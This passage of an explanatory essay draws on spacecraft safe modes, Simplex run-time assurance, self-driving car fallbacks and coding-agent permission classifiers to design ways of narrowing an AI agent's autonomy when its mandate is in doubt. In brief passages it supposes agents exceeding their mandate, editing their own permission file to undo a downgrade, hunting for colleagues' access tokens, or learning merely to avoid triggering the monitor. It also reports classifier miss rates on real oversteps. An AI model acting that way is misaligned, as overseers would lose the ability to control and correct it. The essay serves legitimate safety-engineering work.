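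The New Horizons mission to Pluto shows that a good safe mode can interrupt a mission with little loss of science. On 4 July 2015, ten days before the flyby, the spacecraft's main computer was compressing data while it wrote the flyby commands to memory. Lakdawalla (2015) reports in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* that the two jobs together overloaded the processor. The spacecraft switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode, stopped its observations and signaled Earth. Engineers regained the signal within 90 minutes. The mission's leaders then chose to spend the next few days preparing for the flyby. They gave up 30 of the 496 observations planned from that date, but the main science goals didn't require any of those 30.

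NASA concluded that a timing flaw in the command sequence, not a hardware or software failure, had caused the problem. The spacecraft didn't have to identify the cause, since it would have entered the same mode for many other problems. Similarly, a harness only has to detect that a deletion is doubtful. The user can determine afterwards whether the request was vague or the agent misread it.

Safe mode still interrupts the mission, so designers try to avoid entering it needlessly. Morgan describes *persistence filters*, which require a reading to be out of range a set number of times in a row before the software responds. NASA requires two independent detections where a false alarm would have severe effects. JPL tells designers to respond to unacceptable conditions, not merely unexpected ones. It also tells them to record how close each monitor has come to firing, so that operators can adjust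 its threshold. Such a record would be just as useful for tuning an agent's triggers. A persistence filter would suit a signal such as repeated refusals, but not a deletion, because the first deletion may do all the damage.

Designers also have to decide what happens if nobody answers. When the Saturn spacecraft Cassini had received no commands for several days, its software treated the silence as a communications failure. It entered safe mode, waited 15 hours, and then tried one radio configuration after another, with pauses of five to seven hours, until a command got through. It did not resume its observations in the meantime. An agent whose question goes unanswered can likewise try another way of reaching the user, but it shouldn't treat silence as consent.

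### Manoeuvres that must not stop halfway

Stopping is not always safe. When Cassini arrived at Saturn on 30 June 2004, it had to fire its engine for 96 minutes to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. Harwood (2004), in *Cassini 'go' for Saturn orbit insertion burn*, reports that if the burn had failed or fallen short, the $3.3 billion spacecraft would have flown past Saturn into a useless orbit around the Sun. Signals between Cassini and Earth took 83 minutes to arrive. If a fault had occurred as the burn began, engineers would have learned of it 13 minutes before the burn was due to end, and their reply would have reached Cassini 70 minutes after the scheduled end.

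According to NASA (1999), Cassini normally responded to an unexpected event by halting non-critical activity and waiting for commands. For the burn, engineers prepared the software to isolate a fault, fix it and continue firing the engine. This follows NASA's general rule that completing a critical event takes priority over the spacecraft's safety. According to Morgan, the software continues a critical sequence once it has dealt with the fault, but it never restarts an ordinary sequence that it has cancelled.

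New Horizons had a similar exception. Its July safe mode couldn't have happened during the flyby, because the spacecraft would have been in "encounter mode", in which the computer restarts and rejoins the planned timeline. Because a restart took about seven minutes, planners scheduled every top-priority observation more than once, at least that far apart, so that a single restart couldn't ruin all the attempts.

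*Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* notes that such sequences are especially important when a mission commits to something irreversible. Software agents also run sequences that are dangerous to interrupt. To rename a shared branch, for instance, an agent might copy it under the new name, point the project's automatic tests at the copy, and delete the original. If the harness stops the agent just before the deletion, both branches remain, and colleagues may keep adding work to the original, which the tests no longer cover.

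However, Cassini's exception dealt with doubt about facts. JPL was sure that Cassini should enter orbit. If the agent doubts whether the principal wanted the branch renamed at all, finishing the job could be worse than leaving it half done. The harness should therefore settle any doubt about the mandate before the first step. It should exempt a sequence from interruption only if a developer has listed that sequence in advance, since an agent that could exempt its own work could escape any downgrade.

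### The Simplex architecture

Robots and aircraft usually have to switch to a fallback before anything has gone wrong. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a general way to do this in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The design, *Simplex*, pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify, and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, remove or change any. When it finishes, a small verified program checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the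 final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

A moving machine is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex checks instead whether the machine could still recover after carrying it out:

1. The capable controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state the machine would be in one step later.
3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could keep the machine safe from that state onwards. If it could, the state is *recoverable*.
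4. If the state is recoverable, the command goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over immediately, while the machine is still in a recoverable state.

Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the older control laws can handle.

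The monitor has to act early. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that, because of inertia and delays, a safety controller that takes over too late may be unable to prevent an accident. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit anything yet but is too close for any controller to prevent the crash.

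To see how early, take a robot with a top speed of 2 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s². From top speed it needs $v^2/2a = 4/2 = 2$ metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every 0.5 seconds, the robot can cover another metre between checks. The monitor must therefore switch to braking when an obstacle is within

$$v\,\Delta t + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 1 + 2 = 3 \text{ metres}.$$

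If the obstacle is 3.2 metres away at one check, the robot can keep going. At the next check it will still be at least 2.2 metres from the obstacle, and when the monitor applies the brakes, it will stop with at least 0.2 metres to spare. With a threshold of 2 metres, the monitor would let the robot continue at 2.2 metres, and by the next check the robot could be 1.2 metres from the obstacle, too close to stop in the 2 metres it needs. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes adding such a margin as a common technique, in which designers shrink the recoverable region by the largest change possible in one time step.

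The necessary distance grows quickly with speed. A robot moving at 4 m/s needs 10 metres. Less frequent checks also increase the distance, so the original robot would need 6 metres if the monitor checked only every two seconds.

Sha says that before designers can rely on this arrangement, they must verify that the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switching software, and that the simple part will run on time and work correctly whatever faults the complex part has. For a software agent, corruption is the most serious danger. If an agent can edit the file that lists its own permissions, it can undo the switch, however good the monitor is.

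### Run-time assurance in practice

*Run-time assurance* is the general name for Simplex and related designs that override a controller while it operates. Hobbs and colleagues describe one that the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert. Here the unverified controller was the pilot, and the backup was a single manoeuvre that every pilot knew from training.

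The system's requirements ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system won't act while the aircraft is landing or refuelling in the air, or when a component it relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt it or turn it off. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn it off, leaving them with no protection.

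Engineers therefore had to find out how late the system could act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and began recovering when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the engineers decided that the system should intervene with less than 1.5 seconds left before recovery became impossible, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

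Simplex suits controllers based on neural networks because the monitor doesn't depend on how the network reaches its decisions. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) retrains the network while the backup is in control, using the action that caused the switch as one of the examples, to reduce future switches. The same training might teach a language-model agent to respect its mandate, or only to avoid setting off the monitor. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) adds more backup controllers, each with its own safe region, and checks every proposed action against all of them.

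Hobbs and colleagues also describe a variation that doesn't require a verified backup controller. Before each step, the monitor checks that the backup controller has a complete, working plan for getting from the next state to somewhere safe. If the backup controller can't find one, the machine follows the last plan that passed. For an agent, the equivalent would be to have a tested way of undoing each command before running it.

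### Switching back

The simplest return rule gives control back as soon as the condition that caused the switch has ended. Hobbs and colleagues call this an *unlatched* design. Suppose a robot following a person brakes whenever the gap is less than 3 metres. The robot slows down, the gap grows to 3.1 metres, the capable controller speeds up again, and the gap falls to 2.9. Control can switch at every check. This *chatter* wears out machinery, and *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) warns that switching repeatedly between two stable controllers can make the machine unstable.

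One remedy is *hysteresis*, using a stricter threshold for returning than for leaving. The robot might brake at 3 metres but return to normal only at 4, so that small changes in the gap don't make it switch back and forth. The 2026 design with several backups applies this to a measure of how far the machine is from a stable resting state. If $c$ is the limit of the safe region on that measure, control returns only when the value has fallen to $\alpha c$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.

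Another remedy is to keep the backup controller running for a minimum time, long enough for the machine to settle, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking* proposes. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) instead proposes returning control only if another switch is unlikely in the next $m$ steps. One part of its test compares the safety margin with the rate at which the margin is changing. If a robot's margin is changing by 0.1 metres per step and $m$ is 10, the margin must be at least 1 metre.

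A *latched* design stays in the reduced mode until it meets a separate release condition. The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. Other systems wait for a person to examine the problem and hand control back. Spacecraft safe mode is closer to this second kind. JPL advises operators to send no commands until they fully understand what happened and have a recovery plan, because a hasty command could do more harm than good.

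When the doubt is about a mandate, the harness needs a latch that holds until something the principal has said settles the question. Without the latch, a harness that withdrew the delete command and then checked for trouble would find none, because the agent would no longer be proposing deletions. The harness would restore the command, and the agent would try again. Hysteresis and waiting work for the robot because braking increases its distance from the obstacle. They don't solve this problem, since an agent that waits for an hour knows no more about whether the user meant the server.

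A latch can also make an agent useless if each doubt restricts all of its actions, because after a few hours of minor doubts it might not be allowed to change anything. It is better to latch only the actions in doubt.

### Learning how much autonomy to use

A system could also use people's answers to learn when to ask. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) defines four levels of autonomy, from lowest to highest: a person performs the action, the system asks for approval before acting, the system acts while a person watches and can override it, and the system acts alone. A profile records which levels people allow for each action in each situation. The system chooses the allowed level with the lowest expected cost, including the person's effort, and updates its estimates from approvals, refusals and overrides.

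The system can propose a level that the profile doesn't allow, but it needs a person's permission to try it. Basich and colleagues call this *gated exploration*. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), a follow-up, likewise excludes any plan that uses a disallowed level, however efficient.

In one simulation, a delivery robot had to learn which doors and road crossings on a campus it could manage by itself. On its first run, it asked for approval of 45.8% of its actions. By run 150, it no longer asked for approval and performed 87.5% of its actions alone, leaving the other 12.5% to a person. Learning this took about 275 responses from people. When the robot's start and destination changed on every run, it needed about 450 runs and 375 responses.

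The right fallback can also change during a task. In another simulation, a self-driving car had to enter the oncoming lane to get past an obstacle. Before entering, it could ask for approval and wait. Once in the lane, it couldn't safely stop to wait for a reply, so it was allowed only to act under supervision or hand over control.

These systems learn what people will approve, which isn't the same as what people have permitted. A person might tell a robot "no" at a door because the robot can't open it or because it isn't allowed in the building, and the robot gets the same feedback either way. After forty approved clean-ups, an agent trained this way could predict the forty-first approval with high confidence, even if a colleague started using the server last week. The part worth applying to mandates is gated exploration, in which the agent can suggest that it no longer needs to ask about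 a certain kind of deletion, but a person has to agree.

The learning also depends on what the system can perceive. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can open push doors but not pull doors, and can't tell them apart. Even consistent answers will look random to it, so it will settle at a low level of autonomy. An agent that couldn't distinguish shared branches from private ones would presumably also keep asking, which is annoying but better than guessing.

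### A ladder for software agents

Spacecraft software usually has several responses to a fault, which NASA says should run from least to most severe. A software agent can similarly have a series of increasingly restricted modes, and some coding products already do.

| Mode | What the agent can still do | With the old branches |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible actions only | Anything in the task that it has a tested way to undo | Deletes the local branches after recording how to restore them, and leaves the server alone |
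| Drafting | Prepare changes and messages without applying or sending them | Writes the server deletion command and a list for the user to check |
| Reading | Look at what the user has already let it see | Looks up who owns each branch and whether its work is in the main version |
| Full stop | Report its state | Lists what it has deleted so far and waits |

How much the harness should reduce the agent's autonomy depends on what is in doubt. If the only doubt is whether the user meant to include the server in a deletion request, the agent can draft the server deletions and carry out the local ones as normal. If its instructions came from a file of unknown origin, its drafts may be as untrustworthy as the file, so restricting it to reading is safer. If it has started searching for other people's access tokens, it should stop altogether, because it is misusing its ability to read.

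That last case shows that the order of the ladder isn't fixed. Reading a colleague's private notes can't be undone, so it may be less safe than renaming a file on the user's own machine, which changes something but is easy to undo. Drafting can also have side effects, for example if the agent saves its draft in a shared folder that notifies everyone on the project. A designer should therefore check whether each mode meets the requirements for a safe fallback in each system the agent can reach.

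In the reversible mode, the harness can apply the rule about always having a plan for getting back. Before the agent deletes a local branch, the harness records the identifier of the branch's last change and confirms that it could recreate the branch from that identifier. If it can't, it blocks that deletion, and the deletions it has already allowed can still be undone.

Suppose, however, that the harness lets the server deletion start and then finds, after 14 of the 31 branches are deleted, that one of them belonged to a colleague. A full stop saves the remaining 17 and leaves nothing half-deleted, because each branch is separate, but it doesn't bring back the 14. Version-control servers usually keep the underlying changes for some time, so the agent could recreate those branches if the harness had recorded their identifiers.

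Unless the user has already agreed to automatic restoration, the harness should keep the identifiers safe, tell the user which branches are missing, and offer to restore them. Recreating them automatically would be another change to the shared server, and the user may have wanted some of them gone. The harness should also say how long the server will keep the data, since it may not be able to restore the branches after that.

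Some tools can avoid the halfway state by applying a group of changes all at once or not at all, so the agent would delete either all 31 branches or none. This helps with tasks like the branch renaming, where a partial result is worse than finishing or never starting. For deletions, it mainly means that the harness can request confirmation only once.

### Braking distance and the edge of a mandate

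The robot's monitor works because physics determines how far the robot will travel after it brakes. In a similar example by Hobbs and colleagues, a vehicle with the same braking power is safe as long as the square of its speed is no more than twice its distance from the wall. Engineers can use that formula to prove that the vehicle will never hit the wall, provided their model of it is accurate. Nobody can write such a formula for "clean up old branches". A monitor for that instruction can only estimate where the limit is, so Simplex's guarantee doesn't carry over even if the rest of the design does.

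An agent also has no equivalent of the 3-metre margin. A robot approaches a wall gradually, so the monitor can judge urgency from the remaining distance. But an agent can list and sort branches within its mandate for an hour, then exceed that mandate with the next command.

A monitor for an agent also needs different information from one for a robot. For the systems it studies, *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance* proves that the best switching rule can depend on the current state alone, such as the robot's position and speed. But two agents can be about to run the same command on identical servers when only one is authorised, because their users gave them different instructions earlier. A harness therefore has to treat the whole record of instructions as part of the state.

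But software has an advantage over a robot because it has no momentum. If the harness checks each command before running it, it can hold a deletion for an entire weekend without anything crashing. The agent can stop effectively at once, although processes that don't depend on it, such as a scheduled email or a job running on another machine, will continue. The harness can also test whether a command is reversible, even when it can't tell whether the user authorised it. So when the mandate is in doubt, a limit based on what the agent can undo is much easier to enforce than one based on what the user meant, though it will delay some deletions that the user wanted.

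## Self-driving cars that stop when they are unsure

A car in traffic can't pause as harmlessly as software can. It needs time to slow down, and it may block an ambulance once it has stopped. Driverless taxis also operate in large fleets, so their fallback modes have failed in ways that a single spacecraft's could not.

### Operating limits and fallbacks

Engineers take most of their vocabulary from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. It defines the *operational design domain* as the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as certain roads, weather or times of day. One of its examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

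When a car leaves its domain, or a fault stops it from driving reliably, a person or the system must perform the *fallback*. A person can resume driving. Otherwise, the car must reach a *minimal risk condition*, a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. A Level 3 system relies on a person who is ready to take over. A Level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi, must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

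An operational design domain limits where a machine should act, as a mandate does, but engineers write the domain down in advance, largely in terms of things a car can measure. The vehicle on the military base needs only a map, a clock and a speedometer to check its limits. The domain also describes what the system can handle, rather than what its owner has allowed. A car could be within its domain on a private road where its owner doesn't want it to go.

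Even measurable limits are not sharp cutoffs. In another of the standard's examples, a car that needs visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where they have faded. It continues for a while using its map and the vehicle ahead. When the lines disappear again for longer, it alerts the driver to take over. This resembles the persistence filters on spacecraft.

The minimal risk condition is even vaguer. Under J3016, a Level 4 car can stop in its current path, pull out of traffic or return to its depot, depending on the fault and the circumstances. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2022) distinguishes two ways people use the term. The *attainable* condition is the best the car can reach given all its limitations, including those of its driving software. The *expected* condition is the best it could reach if it were limited only by the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings.

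Suppose a working car stops in a traffic lane beside an empty hard shoulder because its software can't pull over. It has reached the attainable condition but not the expected one. J3016 uses the first meaning, so a developer can meet its definition more easily by building a less capable fallback. The same loophole would exist for an agent. A developer who never built a way to undo a half-finished branch renaming could say that stopping halfway was the safest state the agent could reach.

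### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, sets out a handover in detail. The system drives, but a person in the driver's seat must be available to take over:

1. When the system can't continue, it issues a *transition demand*, telling the driver to take over. If the reason is foreseeable, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point without the driver's help.
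2. The car keeps driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond, the warning must escalate within 4 seconds.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand started. After a severe failure it may begin immediately.
4. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows down in its lane, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².
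5. Once the car has stopped, it stays there until the driver moves it. The driver can't use the system again without restarting the engine.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in the 10 seconds it waits for the driver to take over, and another 163 while braking at the maximum normal rate. It therefore has to issue the demand more than half a kilometre before the motorway ends. This distance is a margin like the robot's 3 metres, but most of it comes from waiting for a person, and people vary a good deal in how quickly they take over.

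The car also has a defined response for when the driver doesn't answer, which many agents that ask questions lack. Requiring an engine restart before self-driving resumes is a latch, but a weak one, because restarting the engine doesn't establish what went wrong. Under the same rule, an agent could regain its delete command whenever the user restarted the program.

J3016 also describes a last resort, the *failure mitigation strategy*, which is a function of the vehicle rather than the driving system. It brings the car to a controlled stop in its path if a Level 3 driver never responds or if something completely disables the driving system. A harness likewise needs to be able to stop its agent without relying on the agent.

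### The global rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary on the January draft by the law firm Sidley, explains that the manufacturer must present a *safety case* rather than meet a single performance measure. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

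The rules exist both as Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries can adopt into their own law, and as UN Regulation No. 185, which lets countries recognise one another's approvals. Regulation No. 185 is still a draft, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave participating countries six months to object, so the regulation can't enter into force before the end of January 2027.

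*The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, describes the fallback requirements in the UN rules for automated driving systems. The rules distinguish driving features that need a *fallback user*, a person who takes control on request, from features that don't. A feature that needs a fallback user must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*.

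The rules state when a car must reach that condition, but not how it should do so or what state it should end up in, according to a summary of proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the proposal, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, for example in the traffic lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed clarifying that a car leaving its operational design domain must at least aim for a safe place that complies with traffic rules, whether or not the feature relies on a fallback user.

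The change from "minimal" to "mitigated" probably reflects how little the condition guarantees. A car that stops in a traffic lane has reduced some risks, but it hasn't made risk as small as possible. BSI, the British standards body, had already dropped the stronger claim. Its *Minimal risk condition* (2020) first described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised", and five months later one that reduces the risk of a crash.

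The new word is less misleading, but it doesn't solve the problem that Stanford CIS identified. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith regrets that J3016 may adopt it too. For four years he has argued for a minimum standard that any stop must meet before it counts.

Without a floor, bad stops can also go unrecorded. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal submitted in April, pointed out that manufacturers had to report when a car needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed, but not when it reached one in an unsafe place or when conflicts arose while it was stopped. A taxi that stopped across a tram line could therefore count as a success. Developers of agents could make the same mistake if they counted how often a downgrade took effect without checking the state in which it left the work.

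Regulators are still working on these questions. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists as open questions how to define the condition, how to assess its risks and what the manufacturer must do afterwards. Another, from October, raises possible requirements for when a car expects remote help and doesn't get it. The GlobalAutoRegs record of the drafting group's spring meetings shows that the first version of the rules left remote assistance for later, although events in San Francisco had already shown why it matters.

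### Between driving and stopping

A car that is unsure can usually do something between driving normally and stopping dead. J3016 lets a Level 4 car enter a "limp-home mode" during its fallback, with limits on its speed or on how it steers and brakes. In one example, a faulty brake pulls the car to one side, and the car corrects its position and limps on until it reaches a minimal risk condition. In another, a computing module fails and a spare takes over long enough to get the car to safety.

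*Remote assistance* can avoid the stop. A car that meets unexpected roadworks can request help, and a person elsewhere gives it a new path. If the car has misclassified an empty bag as a solid obstacle, the person can tell it to drive over the bag. In both cases the assistant provides only information or advice, and the car does all the driving. The assistant's role is much like that of a user answering an agent's question, except that the assistant works for the fleet operator and usually settles a question of fact.

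When the car has to stop, the safer places are harder to reach. ISO (2024), the international standards organisation, treats a straight stop and an in-lane stop as the two simplest manoeuvres. Stopping on the shoulder is harder because the car must check the next lane, move across it and find enough space. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* therefore argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to suit different kinds of degradation.

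A car that waits too long may lose its better options. If one sensor is failing, the car may still be able to pull over, but by the time a second fails, perhaps all it can do is brake. An agent can face the same problem if its access token is about to expire while it is renaming a branch. The agent can finish or reverse the change while the token works, but after that it can only stop and report that two copies of the branch exist.

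However, the hierarchy doesn't specify when a car should use it. ISO's standard excludes methods for detecting that a manoeuvre is necessary, and a good set of stopping places is little use if the car misjudges when to stop.

### San Francisco: a queue for help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But a car would sometimes ask a person for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

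Waymo paused its service in the area and told the cars to park, then returned them to their depots in waves. It blames the gridlock mostly on the scale of the outage and the number of disabled traffic lights. Waymo may be right, but it doesn't say how many requests it received, how long the cars waited or how many blocked a street. If cars got stuck even 1% as often as they crossed successfully, they would have caused about 70 obstructions on roads that were already jammed.

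The confirmation rule had worked in smaller outages, but it failed when the cars' uncertainty had a common cause. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each has a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute. If the cars' problems are independent, the operator receives an average of ten requests a minute, and the number exceeds twenty in fewer than one minute out of 500. A staff that can answer twenty requests a minute would therefore seem large enough.

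If an outage raises the rate to forty a minute, the backlog grows by twenty cars every minute. After five minutes, 100 cars are waiting and the next one faces a five-minute delay. In an ordinary week the operator might never see such a queue, and its average response time would look excellent.

Stopped cars can then make the queue worse. Smith noticed in images from that day that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrive could waste time on a car that can't move until the one in front of it does. He has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests across the industry, and he suspects they might cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

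Smith presents this as speculation, along with the possibility that the assistants could still reach the cars but the cars rejected all their suggestions. Smith also speculates about what would have happened if the power cut had disabled wireless communication too, leaving the cars unable to receive any help. Waymo's report of a backlog supports the queue explanation. Lost communication still matters for planning, because an event that makes cars need help can easily also cut them off from it. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants.

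Smith argues that a system should be called Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. If it pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver wouldn't, Level 3 is arguably the better label. Some of Waymo's cars appeared to stop in intersections. Their fallback seems to have been designed on the assumption that an answer would come soon, and it had no good way to handle a delay.

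Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It described the confirmation checks as a precaution from its early deployment that it was refining to match its current scale. In the threshold formula, this change could reflect a higher $p$, the probability that crossing is right, or a higher $c$, the harm done by asking. Information about an outage raises $p$ because a car can tell that the signal is dark for an ordinary reason. A long queue raises $c$. If an error is as bad as 50 ordinary questions, a backlog that makes each question ten times as bad lowers the threshold from 0.98 to 0.8.

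Waymo describes the first change, which makes the car better informed. It seems a better remedy than the second, which makes the car accept more mistakes. An operator could justify some of the second as well, since a car stopped in an intersection is also dangerous. But an outage may also raise $h$, the harm from a wrong decision, when police are directing traffic by hand and pedestrians are crossing in the dark. A fleet that simply accepted more mistakes whenever its helpers were busy would therefore take its greatest risks in the worst conditions.

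### Wuhan: many cars at once

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of the driverless taxis that the Chinese company Baidu runs in Wuhan stopped in traffic. That many cars are very unlikely to stop together by coincidence, but the number alone isn't enough to identify the shared cause, which could be a software fault, a lost connection, an event on the roads or something else.

How to prevent these stops depends on their cause. Extra remote assistants would help if the cars were waiting for answers, but not if a shared server had failed. Spare computers inside each car wouldn't help if they all ran the same faulty program. Operators can limit the effect of some shared faults by updating only part of a fleet at a time, so that a bad update stops ten cars instead of a hundred.

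Software agents share even more components than self-driving taxis do, and thousands of them may run the same model behind the same permission check. If that check depends on a central service that goes down, a cautious harness will block every risky action by every agent. Blocking is the right default for each agent, but it can halt a company's work within minutes. A revised classifier that flags slightly too many actions could do the same without an outage.

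Waymo's cars sent their requests to a limited staff, but agents' questions may go to many different people. A thousand programmers, for example, can each answer their own agent. The risk of overload is greatest where one person approves actions for many agents, such as an administrator who controls a shared server. A change to the server's login page might make 200 agents unsure whether they still have access, and the administrator would receive 200 versions of the same question at once. The harness could merge these into one if the agents all needed the same permission.

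### Cruise: a fallback that caused the injury

Unlike the cars that caused trouble by standing still in San Francisco and Wuhan, a Cruise car did harm on 2 October 2023 by moving after it had stopped. Cruise was then a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over out of traffic and dragged the woman, who was underneath, about 20 feet.

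A hierarchy of stopping places would normally rank pulling over above stopping in a lane. Here, pulling over relied on the false assumption that nobody was in the way, which the initial stop did not require. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision of this kind.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, analysed the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He argued that relying on a minimal risk condition is inadequate in complex situations, and that the car's automated behaviour after the collision was too aggressive. He also pointed out that it is difficult to build an accurate picture of the scene after a crash. There is particularly good reason to doubt the software's picture of its surroundings when the car has just hit someone it failed to track properly.

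Choosing a better place to stop would not fully answer this criticism. A car that always stays put after an impact might remain on a railway crossing, and one that always clears the road might repeat Cruise's mistake. The choice has to depend on what the car can still establish reliably. If that is very little, a person should decide before the car moves, unless staying is clearly more dangerous.

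Like a car pulling over, a software fallback can involve further action. Suppose a harness detects signs that an agent has damaged a database and automatically restores last night's backup. If the agent did nothing wrong, the restoration erases everyone else's work since that backup. A fallback that changes things needs at least as much checking as the action it interrupts. Blocking further writes would usually do less harm, although it might prevent customers from placing orders.

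### Doubt about the road and doubt about permission

All three cases concern what was happening on the road or whether a system was working, not what a passenger had authorised. A Waymo car at a dark traffic signal had a clear destination and a rule for crossing, and it asked for confirmation that it was safe to apply the rule. These cases therefore provide no evidence about how well a machine can detect that it has exceeded its mandate.

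Driving sometimes raises a question of authority. During the San Francisco outage, police officers directed traffic at some intersections, and an officer's signal overrides the four-way-stop rule. Under draft UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, cars should have strategies for detecting and obeying such instructions, which might come through lights, sirens, signs or recorded messages. If someone in a bright jacket waves a car forward, the car has to determine what the gesture means and whether that person has the right to give it. Some people also deliberately stop robotaxis without any authority to do so.

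Waymo's remedy of acting more decisively doesn't work for most mandates, though. Information about the power cut helped because the cars were unsure about facts. When an agent is unsure what it is authorised to do, a long queue doesn't give it more authority. If the customer's phone line had been busy in *Rowland*, the stockbroker would ordinarily still have had no authority to place the order.

Hiring more helpers is also less useful for an agent than for a self-driving car. Any trained Waymo assistant can recognise an empty bag through a car's cameras, but only the user, or someone with authority over the server, can permit an agent to delete the server's branches. There may be only one such person, and they may be unreachable. A principal who wants work to continue during an absence has to name a deputy beforehand or set rules for the likely questions.

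The problem of simultaneous triggers applies to agents almost unchanged, because it depends on how many requests arrive and how fast people can answer them, regardless of subject. Developers can test for it by triggering every agent at once in a trial environment and measuring how long the last one waits. They can also check what the agents leave in place while they wait, since an agent that has locked a shared project blocks its user's colleagues, much as a car stopped in an intersection blocks traffic.

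## Permission systems that narrow a coding agent's autonomy during a session

A coding agent often has to work out what its user has allowed, and several companies now sell agents that check this automatically. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of the requests, and many had probably stopped reading them. In *auto mode*, a second model reviews the agent's actions instead, and if it keeps blocking them, the harness hands the decisions back to the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in this mode since 14 August.

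### Which actions auto mode checks

Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that only read or search run immediately. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as one that allows a code formatter. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review and reverse them with version control.
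3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second language model that decides whether to block it. This covers most typed commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The command to delete branches on the server would fall in the third tier. Users and administrators can also write fixed rules that forbid certain commands. The harness applies these before it runs the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first stage gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same text and reasons before deciding. Anthropic's results from March 2026 show the effect:

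| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real oversteps | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

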